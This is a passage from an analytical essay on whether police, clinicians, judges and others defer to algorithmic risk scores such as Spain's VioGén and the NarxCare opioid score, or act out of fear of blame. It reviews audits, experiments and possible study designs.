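VioGén began in July 2007 and covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The current rules, set out in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. A police officer, never the victim, completes a form on matters such as threats, jealousy and whether the woman has said she wants to leave. The officer should check her account against other sources, including witnesses, relatives and the man. Officers must complete an assessment before she leaves the station and have up to 72 hours to finalise it.

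The software adds up the weighted answers and converts the total into a risk level. In an earlier version, totals could reach 77 and the medium level began at about 22. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has run the system since its early days, wrote in a statement that items more closely linked to repeat violence carry more weight (quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*). He declined to disclose the exact formula.

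At each level, police must provide protection measures in addition to those required at lower levels. The case numbers are for 31 October 2026 and come from Elia (2026), *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*.

| Level | Active cases | Main protection | Routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | Emergency numbers, safety advice, and contact in person or by phone | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
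| Medium | 16,405 | Occasional patrols at the woman's home and workplace; an escort to court if needed | Within 30 days |
| High | 1,026 | Frequent checks on the man's movements; a request to prosecutors for a tracking device | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | 20 | A permanent police guard for the woman and intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

Until 2025 the scale also had a level below low, called "unappreciated", which held 45% of active cases in 2021. The ministry abolished it partly because some women at that level later suffered serious assaults.

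Officers may raise the computed level if they notice warning signs that the form does not cover and think the woman needs more protection. The level can fall only when an officer completes a new assessment. Officers can also add protective measures without changing the level. If an officer is worried about a woman rated low-risk and sends a patrol past her home but leaves the level unchanged, the override statistics still count the officer as having accepted it.

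### What the 95% figure measures

The 2014 figure predates the current rules and at least two versions of the form. In 2014, an officer could change the computed level by moving a woman from "unappreciated" to "low". That change is no longer possible, so the share of computed levels that officers keep could have risen even if their trust in the software has not changed.

Officers' high agreement with the score is also less surprising in Spain than hotline workers' agreement would be in Allegheny County, where the score comes from records that the workers did not create. A Spanish officer who believes a death threat enters it on the form, and if that raises the computed level, the officer has no need to override it. Officers who want a particular level could also choose their answers to get it, as some American caseworkers did with their checklists.

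Officers can raise the software's risk level but not lower it, so the records don't show when they think a level is too high. Suppose that in 100 cases, officers think the level is too low in five and too high in ten. They disagree with the software 15 times, but the records show only five changes, all upward. The lack of downward changes is therefore not evidence of deference or fear.

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) nevertheless describes officers as trusting the computed risk level despite warning signs, and calls this automation bias. The 95% figure cannot establish this bias because it covers all cases, including those where the officer and the software were both right.

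### Women killed after going to the police

The AI Incident Database's *Incidente 747* records the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her after VioGén rated her risk as low. Such cases show that low ratings can be disastrously wrong, but they don't show how often this happens.

Eticas tried to estimate this from public court records. Between 2009 and 2019, partners or former partners killed 475 women in the parts of Spain that use VioGén. Of these women, 126 had reported violence to the police. Judges had granted protection orders to 55 of the 126, and the other 71 (56%) had none.

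Eticas calls the 71 cases false negatives and treats them as women whom VioGén had rated "unappreciated" or "low". But the court records contain protection orders, not VioGén ratings, and a judge can refuse an order to a woman with a high rating or grant one to a woman with a low rating. Of the women who died after going to the police, 56% therefore had no protection order, but the share who had a low rating could be quite different.

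More recent figures also don't include the women's risk levels. Elia reports that 13 of the 47 women killed by partners or former partners in 2026, up to 23 November, had made a previous complaint, and that eight had restraining orders in force when they died. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), the government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system works.

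Even a complete count of deaths by risk level would be easy to misread, because so many women are rated low. If 84,000 women were rated low and 16,000 higher, and men killed 1 in 10,000 of the low-rated women and 5 in 10,000 of the others, about eight women would die in each group. About half the deaths would follow a low rating, even though the higher-rated women were five times as likely to be killed.

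Killings are also very hard to predict. In 2019 the ministry added a separate scale for lethal violence, which its developers say identifies 84% of homicide cases but also flags 40% of other cases. In the first half of 2021, there were about three killings for every 10,000 police reports, even counting killings of women who had never made a report. At that rate, the scale would flag roughly 4,000 of every 10,000 women, including two or three of the three who were later killed. Police could not guard all 4,000, so some women will die after an officer reasonably decides against the strongest protection.

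### An audit from the outside

In an external algorithm audit, an independent organisation examines how a system works and affects people, often without access to its code or data. Eticas first approached the ministry in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential internal audit, which never took place. In 2021 it began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, a charity for survivors of domestic violence. They interviewed 31 women and two representatives of the foundation, surveyed seven lawyers, and studied published research on VioGén as well as the court records.

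Over 80% of the women interviewed described difficulties with the questionnaire. Many had gone to the police straight after an assault and struggled to remember events or put them in order. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. If a woman in that state does not mention earlier violence, both the software and the officer may underestimate her risk. The officer would then keep the low risk level because it matches what the officer knows, rather than out of deference or fear of blame.

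The women came from the foundation's own network of survivors, and Eticas accepts that the results may not apply to victims in general. Eticas also did not interview any police officers, which matters more for the question of motive. Its statement that officers are "delegating their agency onto the system" is an inference from the 95% figure.

Eticas also concludes that VioGén gave systematically lower scores to women without children. Its evidence is that 6 of 21 murdered women without children had protection orders, compared with 48 of 100 with children. The records again cover orders rather than scores, and with only 21 women in one group, the gap could be due to chance.

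Eticas did not vary any feature of the cases it examined, so it could not measure how much a low risk level influenced the officers who saw it. An audit study can measure this kind of effect because researchers send decision-makers matched applicants who differ in one feature.

### Why an officer might keep a low level

Officers may defer to the risk score because they trust it. Eticas reports that only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers involved with VioGén specialised in gender violence. A non-specialist could sensibly give the result considerable weight, because the developers tested an earlier version of the form on 3,907 cases, far more than that officer is likely to have handled.

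Following the computed level may also protect an officer from blame. The officer's answers and the level go to the judge and prosecutor with the police report, so if the victim is later killed, the officer could show that they had followed procedure. An inquiry could still fault the officer for the answers, for example if they recorded no threats when a neighbour had described several.

But an officer who thinks a woman is in danger would not leave her at a low risk level just to avoid blame, unless raising the level had some other drawback.

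The extra workload could discourage officers from raising a woman's risk level. Moving a woman without court measures from low to medium increases her routine reassessments from about four a year to twelve, and adds patrols and possibly escorts. The software assigns the level automatically, so keeping it takes no effort, much as with the default rules in Allegheny County. Eticas cites Estévez Mendoza (2020) as observing that officers relied more on the computed level when the pandemic increased their workload, but has no data of its own on this.

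An officer may have time to raise the risk level but no patrols to send. The rules require officers to inform their superiors when the required protection exceeds what they can provide, and to record the problem in VioGén. An officer who expects reporting the shortage to achieve nothing might leave the level low, or save the available patrols for a woman in greater danger. In *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026), a senior prosecutor complains that resources are barely sufficient. The article is mainly about overloaded or missing units for assessing victims, so it is only indirect evidence about police patrols.

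Resources also influenced the formula, because the designers of an earlier version set the cut-offs partly to keep the number of women at each level in proportion to the protection available. The ministry says that the cut-offs do not move as cases come in, and there is evidently no fixed quota, since the number of women rated medium or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to 9,000 in 2021 and more than 17,000 in October 2026. Eticas therefore goes too far in concluding that the system gives only as many "extreme" ratings as it has resources for. Limited resources may still have led the designers to set the cut-offs too high. If so, an officer who trusted the software would unknowingly treat a rationing decision as a pure estimate of risk.

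### Data that could separate the reasons

The most useful addition would be to record the officer's own estimate of the risk before and after the software displays a level. If the estimate stays high but the officer keeps the low level, the reason is more likely to be workload, lack of resources or protection from blame than trust in the software. Officers could also record when they would have lowered a level if the rules had allowed it.

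Researchers could then compare similar cases on busy and quiet shifts. If officers raise the risk level more often when they have time, workload affects their decisions. Researchers could test the effect of resources by comparing police units with and without spare patrols. Records of protection that officers could not provide would help to tell these units apart.

Officers' desire to protect themselves from blame is harder to isolate. Researchers could compare warning signs that leave a written trace, such as a logged emergency call, with equally serious ones that an officer only hears about. Officers who want to protect themselves should respond more to the logged call, because an inquiry could find it. Officers who trust the software have less reason to treat the two differently, although they may still give the logged call more weight if written records are more reliable.

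Data on later assaults would help show which low risk levels were mistaken, but only if combined with records of what the police did. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that police data usually omit interventions, so a woman whom the police successfully protected looks as if she was at low risk. An officer who rightly raised her risk level would then seem to have been too cautious. The Spanish rules make protective measures compulsory but only recommend recording them in the system.

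Outside researchers cannot currently make these comparisons. Martínez, García and colleagues say in *Policía predictiva* that lack of transparency and scarcity of data prevent anyone outside the ministry from using the system's information to detect problems or propose improvements.

### The Catalan prison tool

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend after release. Staff make the final assessment, which seems to match the tool's in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Eticas says staff apparently accept the tool's result by default, but as with VioGén, frequent agreement alone does not prove that they do.

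The Catalan authorities have been more open to outside scrutiny. Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* reports that the Justice Department commissioned an external audit in 2023, which found the tool's predictive capacity robust. If the tool predicts well, staff have more reason to agree with it, but they might still agree to protect themselves from blame.

Prison staff, unlike Spanish police officers, can lower a computed level. Castillo Ocaranza found that the prison tool tends to be more lenient than the professionals. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) mentions reports of several cases in which staff lowered a high score and justified the change, but prosecutors still cited the original score when opposing release. Staff who know this may expect the original score to count against them if a prisoner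 they judged safe commits another crime.

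## Overdose risk scores and opioid prescribing

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault was in severe pain at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, waiting for an MRI before a hip replacement. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, she recalls a nurse practitioner telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics". The nurse practitioner may have believed that opioids would endanger Amirault, or may have worried about having to explain the prescription later.

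The open question in American medicine is mostly why clinicians refuse to prescribe after high risk scores, whereas in Spain it is why police officers accept so many low ratings. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and state medical boards investigate doctors for prescribing opioids, but patients can also complain to a board about a refusal.

### What the scores use

Narx Scores come from NarxCare, software made by Bamboo Health. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use it, according to the company's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*. The software summarises data from a state's prescription drug monitoring program, a database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. It shows prescribers and pharmacists two kinds of three-digit number, which are easy to confuse.

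A Narx Score ranks a patient's exposure to opioids, sedatives or stimulants against that of other people in the state's database. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) gives an example for opioids. The patient's average rankings, on a scale from 0 to 99, are 77 for number of prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlapping prescriptions. With weights of 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2, the weighted average is 63. The last digit of the score is the number of active opioid prescriptions. This patient has two, so the score is 632.

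A Narx Score does not estimate the chance of any event, so it is not strictly a risk score. A patient who takes a large dose as guidelines recommend, using one doctor and one pharmacy, should score between 200 and 500. Someone who takes only sedatives gets an opioid score above zero, because the company wants to remind doctors that combining sedatives with opioids is dangerous.

The Overdose Risk Score is a separate number from 000 to 999. Bamboo Health built it from data on more than 5,000 overdose deaths in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016, and on 500,000 patients of similar age and sex who took controlled drugs and did not die of an overdose. The first version has nine inputs. Total opioid dose over the past year has the most weight, about 25–30%, followed by the number of pharmacies the patient has used in two years. The model has no data on mental illness, lung disease or earlier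 overdoses.

That version also counts drugs such as buprenorphine, which doctors prescribe to treat opioid addiction, towards the opioid dose. A patient can therefore get a higher score for being in treatment. Bamboo Health has since introduced a version that handles these drugs differently.

Clinicians could easily have thought the scores drew on more data than they did. A product sheet from DC Health (2019) said NarxCare's predictive scores might include medical claims, health records and criminal justice data. Bamboo Health now says NarxCare has never contained such data. A doctor who had read the sheet would have had a mistaken reason to defer to the score.

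### How well the overdose score predicts

In the data used to build the model, the odds of an overdose death were 29 times as high for people scoring 800 or more as for people scoring below 200. An older tutorial, Texas PMP's *Overdose Risk Score*, put the figure at more than 300 times for scores of 900 and above. The relationship was much weaker when Bamboo Health tested the model in another state, on about 400 people who died between 2017 and 2023 and 32,000 who did not. People scoring 600 or more had 4.4 times the odds of those below 200, and for scores in the 400s the difference could have been due to chance. More than half of the people who died had scored below 200.

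The company's explanation is that illegal opioids, which prescription databases do not record, had become a much larger cause of death. A clinician who learned from the tutorial could therefore sincerely believe a high score and still greatly overestimate the danger.

Bamboo Health also reports that the model's precision, the share of flagged people who died, was 75% in the original data. This is consistent with the company's other figures only if the calculation used equal numbers of people who died and people who survived. The model flagged 57% of those who died and 19% of survivors, so 100 people from each group would produce 57 correct flags and 19 false ones, or 75% precision. But the full dataset had about 100 survivors for every death. At that ratio, 100 deaths and 10,000 survivors would produce 57 correct flags and 1,900 false ones, so only 3% of flagged people would have died.

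In the second state, the model flagged 63% of those who died and 59% of those who did not, which is hardly better than chance. However, the published counts imply that this calculation used a cut-off below 200, so it is of little use for judging the high scores that lead to refusals. The odds ratio of 4.4 is more relevant to those scores.

Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild Bamboo Health's model from its published description, using California's prescription database and a national set of insurance claims. The precision of their versions ranged from 1% to 32%, which they contrast with the company's 75%. But the outcomes they predicted occurred in only about 1% of patients in one dataset and 11% in the other. At those rates, a model with the accuracy Bamboo Health reported would have a precision of about 3% in the first dataset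 and 27% in the second, so the low figures are poor evidence that the score performs worse than the company claimed. Wang and colleagues also had to predict addiction treatment and opioid-related diagnoses instead of overdose deaths, and they acknowledge that this limits the comparison.

The Narx Score for opioids has some value as a first screen for misuse. Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *CTN-0138*, summarise their earlier comparison of the score with a World Health Organization questionnaire on risky drug use. At least 70% of the time, a randomly chosen patient with risky use had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, compared with 50% by chance. The study covered 1,523 people collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies, according to a press release from Bamboo Health. The company's president said in the release that the study confirmed that NarxCare helps clinicians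 assess the risk of overdose death, but the study did not measure that risk. Cochran and colleagues have since designed a trial in 80 Ohio pharmacies, half of which will give patients with moderate or high scores a short questionnaire to identify false alarms.

In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody had tested how NarxCare affects patients' health or clinicians' decisions.

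### The maker's warnings

Bamboo Health says repeatedly that clinicians should not use anything in NarxCare as the sole justification for providing or refusing a drug. In a fact sheet, Bamboo Health (2023) adds that the overdose score is not for time-critical decisions. The company also says the score is not for law enforcement, although each state decides who can see its prescription data.

Other guidance has been less clear. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare & the Overdose Risk Score* (2023) describes the score as an indicator of "the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death", but the company now tells patients that the score does not predict whether anyone will die of an overdose. McElfresh and colleagues found user guides that recommended particular actions for particular score ranges, while marketing materials described the score as only for raising awareness.

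Given the warnings, a doctor cannot properly cite the score alone to justify refusing opioids, or to justify prescribing them when the score is low. But the doctor may still expect an investigator to notice a high score beside a large prescription.

### Why a refusal is ambiguous

Suppose a patient who has taken the same opioid dose for years moves to a new town, and the new doctor sees an overdose score of 650 and refuses to keep prescribing it. As with an investigation in Allegheny County, the record would not show whether the doctor believed the score or feared blame, here from the DEA, a court or an employer. Cochran and colleagues note that courts have imposed large financial penalties on pharmacies for dispensing too many opioids, so a pharmacist who refuses to fill a prescription may be following the policy of an employer worried about such penalties. Clinicians, like judges, may also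 cite a score to justify a decision they had already made, since blaming a number is easier than accusing a patient of lying.

Refusing a prescription is not clearly safer for a patient who already depends on opioids. The patient may go into withdrawal or turn to illegal drugs, which are more likely to kill them. Justified caution is therefore a more convincing explanation when a doctor declines to start someone on opioids than when a doctor cuts off a long-term user. Fear of blame favours refusal in both cases, because a doctor who refuses has not signed a prescription that could be blamed for later harm.

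### What prescribers and pharmacists say

No published study appears to include interviews with clinicians about both NarxCare and their fear of sanctions. The closest evidence covers only one of these topics.

For *The DEA would come in and destroy you*, Sedney, Haggerty and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten primary care doctors and ten specialists in West Virginia, which had passed a law limiting opioid prescriptions in 2018. The doctors described investigators closing colleagues' practices and confiscating records, sometimes without bringing charges. One said the fear of losing a licence or going to prison "will take over". Doctors said they withheld opioids even when they thought a patient needed them, which is defensive caution in the strict sense. They also cut back on opioids for cancer patients and existing long-term users, although the law explicitly exempted both groups.

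The same prescribers said they had become more moderate as they learned about the harm opioids do, so their beliefs had changed along with their fear. The questions covered the law, prescribing habits and patient care, not risk scores. Some doctors thought their colleagues had been reported to the DEA by pharmacists. If a pharmacist uses NarxCare and can see the same high score as the prescriber, the prescriber's worry about being reported could make the score more intimidating.

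A survey of Australian pharmacists, by contrast, varied the computer's warning but not the blame. In *What influences Australian pharmacists' decisions to supply opioids?*, Picco, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked 598 pharmacists to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to supply opioids in invented cases. Australia's monitoring systems show coloured alerts instead of a risk score. Compared with a green alert, a red alert for multiple prescribers lowered the rating by 3.8 points, and a red alert for a high dose lowered it by 2.8. Raising the prescribed dose from 20 to 80 milligrams of oxycodone a day lowered it by only 0.26.

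Pharmacists therefore reacted about ten times as strongly to a warning about dose as to the dose itself. The alerts cover everything a patient has received in the past 90 days and may reveal drugs from other doctors, so this reaction need not be automation bias. Every case had a red or green alert, so the experiment cannot show whether red alerts made pharmacists stricter or green ones made them more relaxed. The survey was anonymous and pharmacists could not be blamed for their answers, but they may have answered as they would at work, where they could be.

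The pharmacists also estimated how often in the past three months they had refused to supply a medicine because of an alert. The average was 16% of the time in Victoria, about 14% in New South Wales and Queensland, and 3.5% in Western Australia. A legal duty to check the system does not explain these differences well, because checking is voluntary in both New South Wales and Western Australia. Western Australia's system was newer, so its pharmacists may have seen fewer alerts.

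### Clinics that refuse without a score

An audit study tests what decision-makers do when they don't know anyone is studying them. The applicants match in every feature but one, so any consistent difference in treatment must come from that feature.

Lagisetty, Healy and colleagues (2019), in *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids*, used this "secret shopper" method in Michigan between June and October 2018. They first called 667 clinics to find those that accepted both new patients with private insurance and new patients with Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. A research assistant then called each eligible clinic, posing as the son or daughter of a woman who needed a doctor, and asked, "is it okay if my mother takes opioids for pain?" The researchers randomly chose which insurance the caller mentioned.

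Of the 194 clinics that completed the call, 79 (41%) said their practitioners would not take the patient and 81 (42%) offered her an appointment. Another 33 asked for more information. The caller told these clinics that the patient took two or three low-strength oxycodone tablets a day for back pain after an old car accident. One then accepted her, four refused, and most of the rest said the doctor would decide about opioids after a first visit.

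The type of insurance made no detectable difference. The odds of accepting her were about three times as high at clinics with more than three practitioners as at single-practitioner clinics. A doctor in a larger practice may be less afraid because colleagues can support the decision, but larger practices also have more staff to handle the paperwork. Receptionists may also have misstated what their doctors would do.

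In a second audit, *Assessing reasons for decreased primary care access for individuals on prescribed opioids*, Lagisetty, MacLeod and colleagues (2020) varied the patient's history. Callers posing as patients phoned each clinic twice. In one call they said their previous doctor had retired, and in the other they said the doctor had stopped prescribing opioids for unspecified reasons, which might suggest misuse. Physician's Weekly reports that 452 clinics in nine states answered both calls between May and July 2019. At 43% of them, staff said in both calls that their providers would not prescribe opioids.

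Another 32% would schedule both patients and might continue their opioids, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Patients who take opioids for pain can't get in the door*. The remaining 25% gave mixed answers, and in those clinics the patient whose doctor had retired was nearly twice as likely to get an appointment than the other patient. Lagisetty thought this made it harder to rule out stigma. Staff might also have suspected addiction or feared taking on a patient another doctor had dropped. Many clinics that refused cited new policies, fear of legal consequences or administrative burdens, according to Pain News Network's *Nearly Half of Primary Care Clinics Won't Take New Patients*.

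No caller in either audit presented a risk score, so these refusals show how cautious clinics are without one. They are also a reason to be careful in interpreting cases like Amirault's. If about four in ten clinics turn away a patient on opioids without seeing a score, many of the patients refused after a high score would probably have had trouble getting care anyway.

### An audit that could separate the motives

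To separate deference to a risk score from fear of legal consequences, researchers would need to vary both the score and the doctor's legal exposure in the same study. An audit in Ontario provides a simple model. In *Examining Access to Primary Care for People With Opioid Use Disorder*, an actor called 383 family doctors, posing at random as a patient in treatment for diabetes or for opioid addiction. The doctors' offices offered an appointment in 11% of the diabetes calls and 4% of the opioid addiction calls.

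Matched patients would have a high overdose score, a low one or none. Half of the clinicians would work under their usual legal exposure, and the other half would have a written promise of legal and financial support if someone challenged their decision. These invented refusal rates show how the results might look:

| | No score | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual legal exposure | 40% | 30% | 60% |
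| Reduced legal exposure | 30% | 25% | 40% |

The two rows differ, which they would not if clinicians were only deferring to the score. Without a score, refusals fall from 40% to 30% when clinicians have protection, which suggests a general fear of prescribing opioids. A high score adds 20 percentage points to refusals under the usual exposure but only 10 with protection, so clinicians may also fear contradicting a high score. Protection also shrinks the effect of a low score from 10 points to 5, as would happen if some clinicians had been using the low score as cover.

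Even this pattern could arise without any fear of contradicting the score. Protection raises the level of risk at which clinicians refuse to prescribe, and there may be fewer patients near the new threshold than near the old one, so a high score could change fewer decisions. Researchers should therefore also ask clinicians to estimate each patient's risk. If high scores increased refusals without increasing those estimates, fear would explain the refusals much better than deference.

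The study would need about 730 patients in each of the six groups, or nearly 4,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 20 points to 10 with statistical significance. By comparison, the second Lagisetty audit involved 904 calls.

A harder problem is that the software calculates the score from a prescription history that the clinician can also see. Patients with the same history should have the same score, so researchers could not give one a false score without tampering with a medical record, and false entries in a state database might later mislead a real doctor. Researchers could show some clinicians the old version of the overdose score and others the new one, since the two may differ for a patient on buprenorphine, but deliberately using a version that the company has replaced would be hard to justify.

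Telephone calls would not work either, because receptionists usually decide before anyone looks up a score. Actors would have to see clinicians, which would take appointments from real patients, and they could break drug laws if they left with an opioid prescription. The researchers could stop each visit before the clinician issued a prescription, but they would then be measuring whether clinicians intended to prescribe.

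Researchers also cannot suspend the DEA's powers. An employer or insurer could promise to pay for a doctor's defence, but not to keep the doctor out of prison. A medical board could reassure doctors, but some would take this as medical advice that prescribing was safe. Increasing the pressure could also change doctors' beliefs about safety, and is harder to defend ethically. *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing* reports a trial in San Diego County involving 826 clinicians whose patients had died of overdoses. Those who received a letter from the medical examiner about the death prescribed 9.7% less opioid medication over the next three months. The letter may have made them feel watched, but it also gave them a good reason to think opioids were more dangerous than they had assumed.

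A more practical design would randomly show or hide real patients' true scores, as Northampton County did with families, and promise some clinicians support. This would avoid deception and false records. Clinicians could still refuse some patients drugs they need, so a second clinician should review refusals quickly.

No study appears to have varied both an overdose score and clinicians' legal exposure in this way. The closest is a trial by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Its tool, STORM, uses full medical records to estimate the chance of an overdose or suicide-related event. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019) describes a March 2018 policy that required medical centres to review the care of patients in the top 1% of scores. Half of the centres, chosen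 at random, also learned that they would face extra oversight and coaching if they completed fewer than 97% of the reviews within six months. The agency also randomly assigned each centre to extend its reviews to the top 5% after either 9 or 15 months.

The trial therefore varied both the score that triggered action and the pressure on hospitals to complete reviews. Hospitals were not pressured to avoid prescribing, and the pressure was not directed at individual doctors. Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022) examined whether patients in the oversight group had fewer serious adverse events, but that outcome cannot show why a doctor continued or stopped a drug.

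Strombotne, Legler and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, found that high-risk patients had lower all-cause mortality when a team from several disciplines had to review their cases. The reviews themselves may have helped patients. A review could lead to a referral to a pain specialist or a supply of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, so doctors had options besides prescribing as before or refusing. Doctors who feared blame might also have welcomed a review because the team would share responsibility for the decision.

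## Experiments that vary the score or the blame

Written cases avoid most of the problems of a field audit, because no patient goes without a drug and no actor breaks the law. An experimenter can give two people the same case with different risk scores, or the same score with different reasons to fear a mistake, but most experiments have done only one of these.

### One case with different scores

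In *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*, Trail (2024) surveyed about 250 people in the United States with experience of child welfare or juvenile law. Nearly all were lawyers, but 10 were judges and 13 were law students. They read two cases inspired by real disputes in Texas and decided them as if they were the judge. One case involved neglect and possibly medical neglect of Jonas, who was 10, and the other involved possible neglect of Carlos, who was 5.

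For each boy, participants rated on a six-point scale how likely they were to order state custody, order a foster home, or leave him with his mother. They then saw a low, medium or high risk score, chosen at random, and answered the same questions again. The table shows how the second answers of people who saw a medium or high score differed from those of people who saw a low one, after adjusting for their first answers.

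| | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas: state custody | +0.29 | +0.61 |
| Jonas: foster home | +0.17 | +0.72 |
| Jonas: stay with mother | −0.31 | −0.88 |
| Carlos: state custody | +0.37 | +0.79 |
| Carlos: foster home | +0.35 | +0.78 |
| Carlos: stay with mother | −0.31 | −0.78 |

Only the effect of a medium score on sending Jonas to a foster home could easily be due to chance. Trail concludes that even a moderate score raises concern about a child's safety. But every participant saw a score, and people who saw a medium score were compared with people who saw a low one, so the difference may have arisen because the low score reassured people while the medium score changed nothing. Participants had also answered once before they saw any score, so comparing their answers before and after could show which happened, but the published estimates only compare the groups with each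 other.

On the state custody question, the step from a low to a medium score had almost the same effect as the step from medium to high (0.29 and 0.32 for Jonas, 0.37 and 0.42 for Carlos), which shows no sign of asymmetric reliance. On the other questions, the step from medium to high had the larger effect, especially for Jonas.

Nobody would hold these participants responsible for what happened to a fictional child, so deference explains the results more naturally than fear of blame. They were also told that the algorithm was 90% accurate, which would make it more accurate than any of the real tools Trail discusses. Someone who believed that had a good reason to change their answer. Even so, the best predictor of a participant's second answer was their first.

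### Real applicants to a university

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which used real decisions and found almost no effect. Admissions officers at a selective US university saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. This let them vary the score without using a model they knew to be worse.

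The two models scored 14,305 applicants differently, typically by one or two points. Officers admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33) could be due to chance, and it did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores.

Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. But the university admits so few people that an increase of one percentage point would raise admissions by about a quarter. The experiment therefore does not rule out an effect that would matter to applicants.

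The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have relied on it while ignoring small differences in score, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and the models predicted the university's own past decisions, so the score gave experienced officers little information they could not work out themselves. The officers also had little to fear from contradicting it, since admitting an average student rarely causes a scandal.

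### Scores that change what people weigh

Older experiments suggest that a score can change which considerations people think about, as well as how risky they think someone is. For *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave 340 judges a written case about a drug offence. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and only some of the judges received risk assessment information. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the estimated chance that a judge would choose jail or prison:

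| | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| More affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The average for the two defendants is about 53% in both columns, so a study that ignored their wealth would have found no effect.

Neither of the two usual explanations predicts this reversal, because the risk information was the same for both defendants. If judges had averaged it with their own estimates, their estimates for the two defendants should have moved closer together. If they had feared contradicting it, they should have become stricter or more lenient with both. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan suggest that poverty makes a defendant seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another, and that the risk information shifted judges' attention from blame to risk.

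Green and Chen (2021) studied this possibility in *Algorithmic risk assessments can alter human decision-making processes in high-stakes government contexts*. Lee and colleagues summarise the paper's laboratory evidence as showing that risk scores can change how people weigh risk against other considerations, which can undermine a policy's aims even when predictions improve. In the threshold model, giving risk more weight lowers the threshold for restriction, as fear of blame does. A caseworker who normally balances a child's safety against the harm of an intrusive visit might think mainly about safety after seeing any score, even a low one.

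The newer experiments do not contradict this. Everyone in the experiments by Trail and by Lee and colleagues saw a score, so comparing the groups could not reveal an effect of merely seeing one. The Dane County trial compared cases with and without a printout, and commissioners set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way. If scores generally made people weigh risk more heavily, bail should have been more common in cases with a printout. The effect may therefore be limited to cases like the one Skeem, Scurich and Monahan chose, in which a judge could reasonably impose either probation or incarceration.

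### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Other experiments measure blame directly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), American adults acted as mock jurors in a lawsuit over a cancer patient's treatment. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams, or an unusual dose of 4,500 milligrams. The doctor had either accepted the advice or rejected it and given the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

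Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American and German participants. The table gives the average ratings, where a lower number means more blame.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
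| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

In 2020, rejecting the AI's advice to give the standard dose lowered the rating by 1.90 points, while rejecting its advice to give the unusual dose lowered it by only 0.54. These figures combine the effect of rejecting the advice with the effect of the dose, since a doctor who rejected the standard dose gave an unusual one, which jurors dislike in itself. Among doctors who gave the same dose, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68, whether or not the AI had recommended it.

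The same calculation for the 2023 American sample gives 0.42 points for following the AI. Tacconelli and colleagues report that they replicated the earlier result, and the order of the four ratings is the same. However, following the AI gave only about a third as much protection as in the earlier study. Public attitudes may have changed, but the two studies also recruited through different companies, and the second excluded a larger share of its participants.

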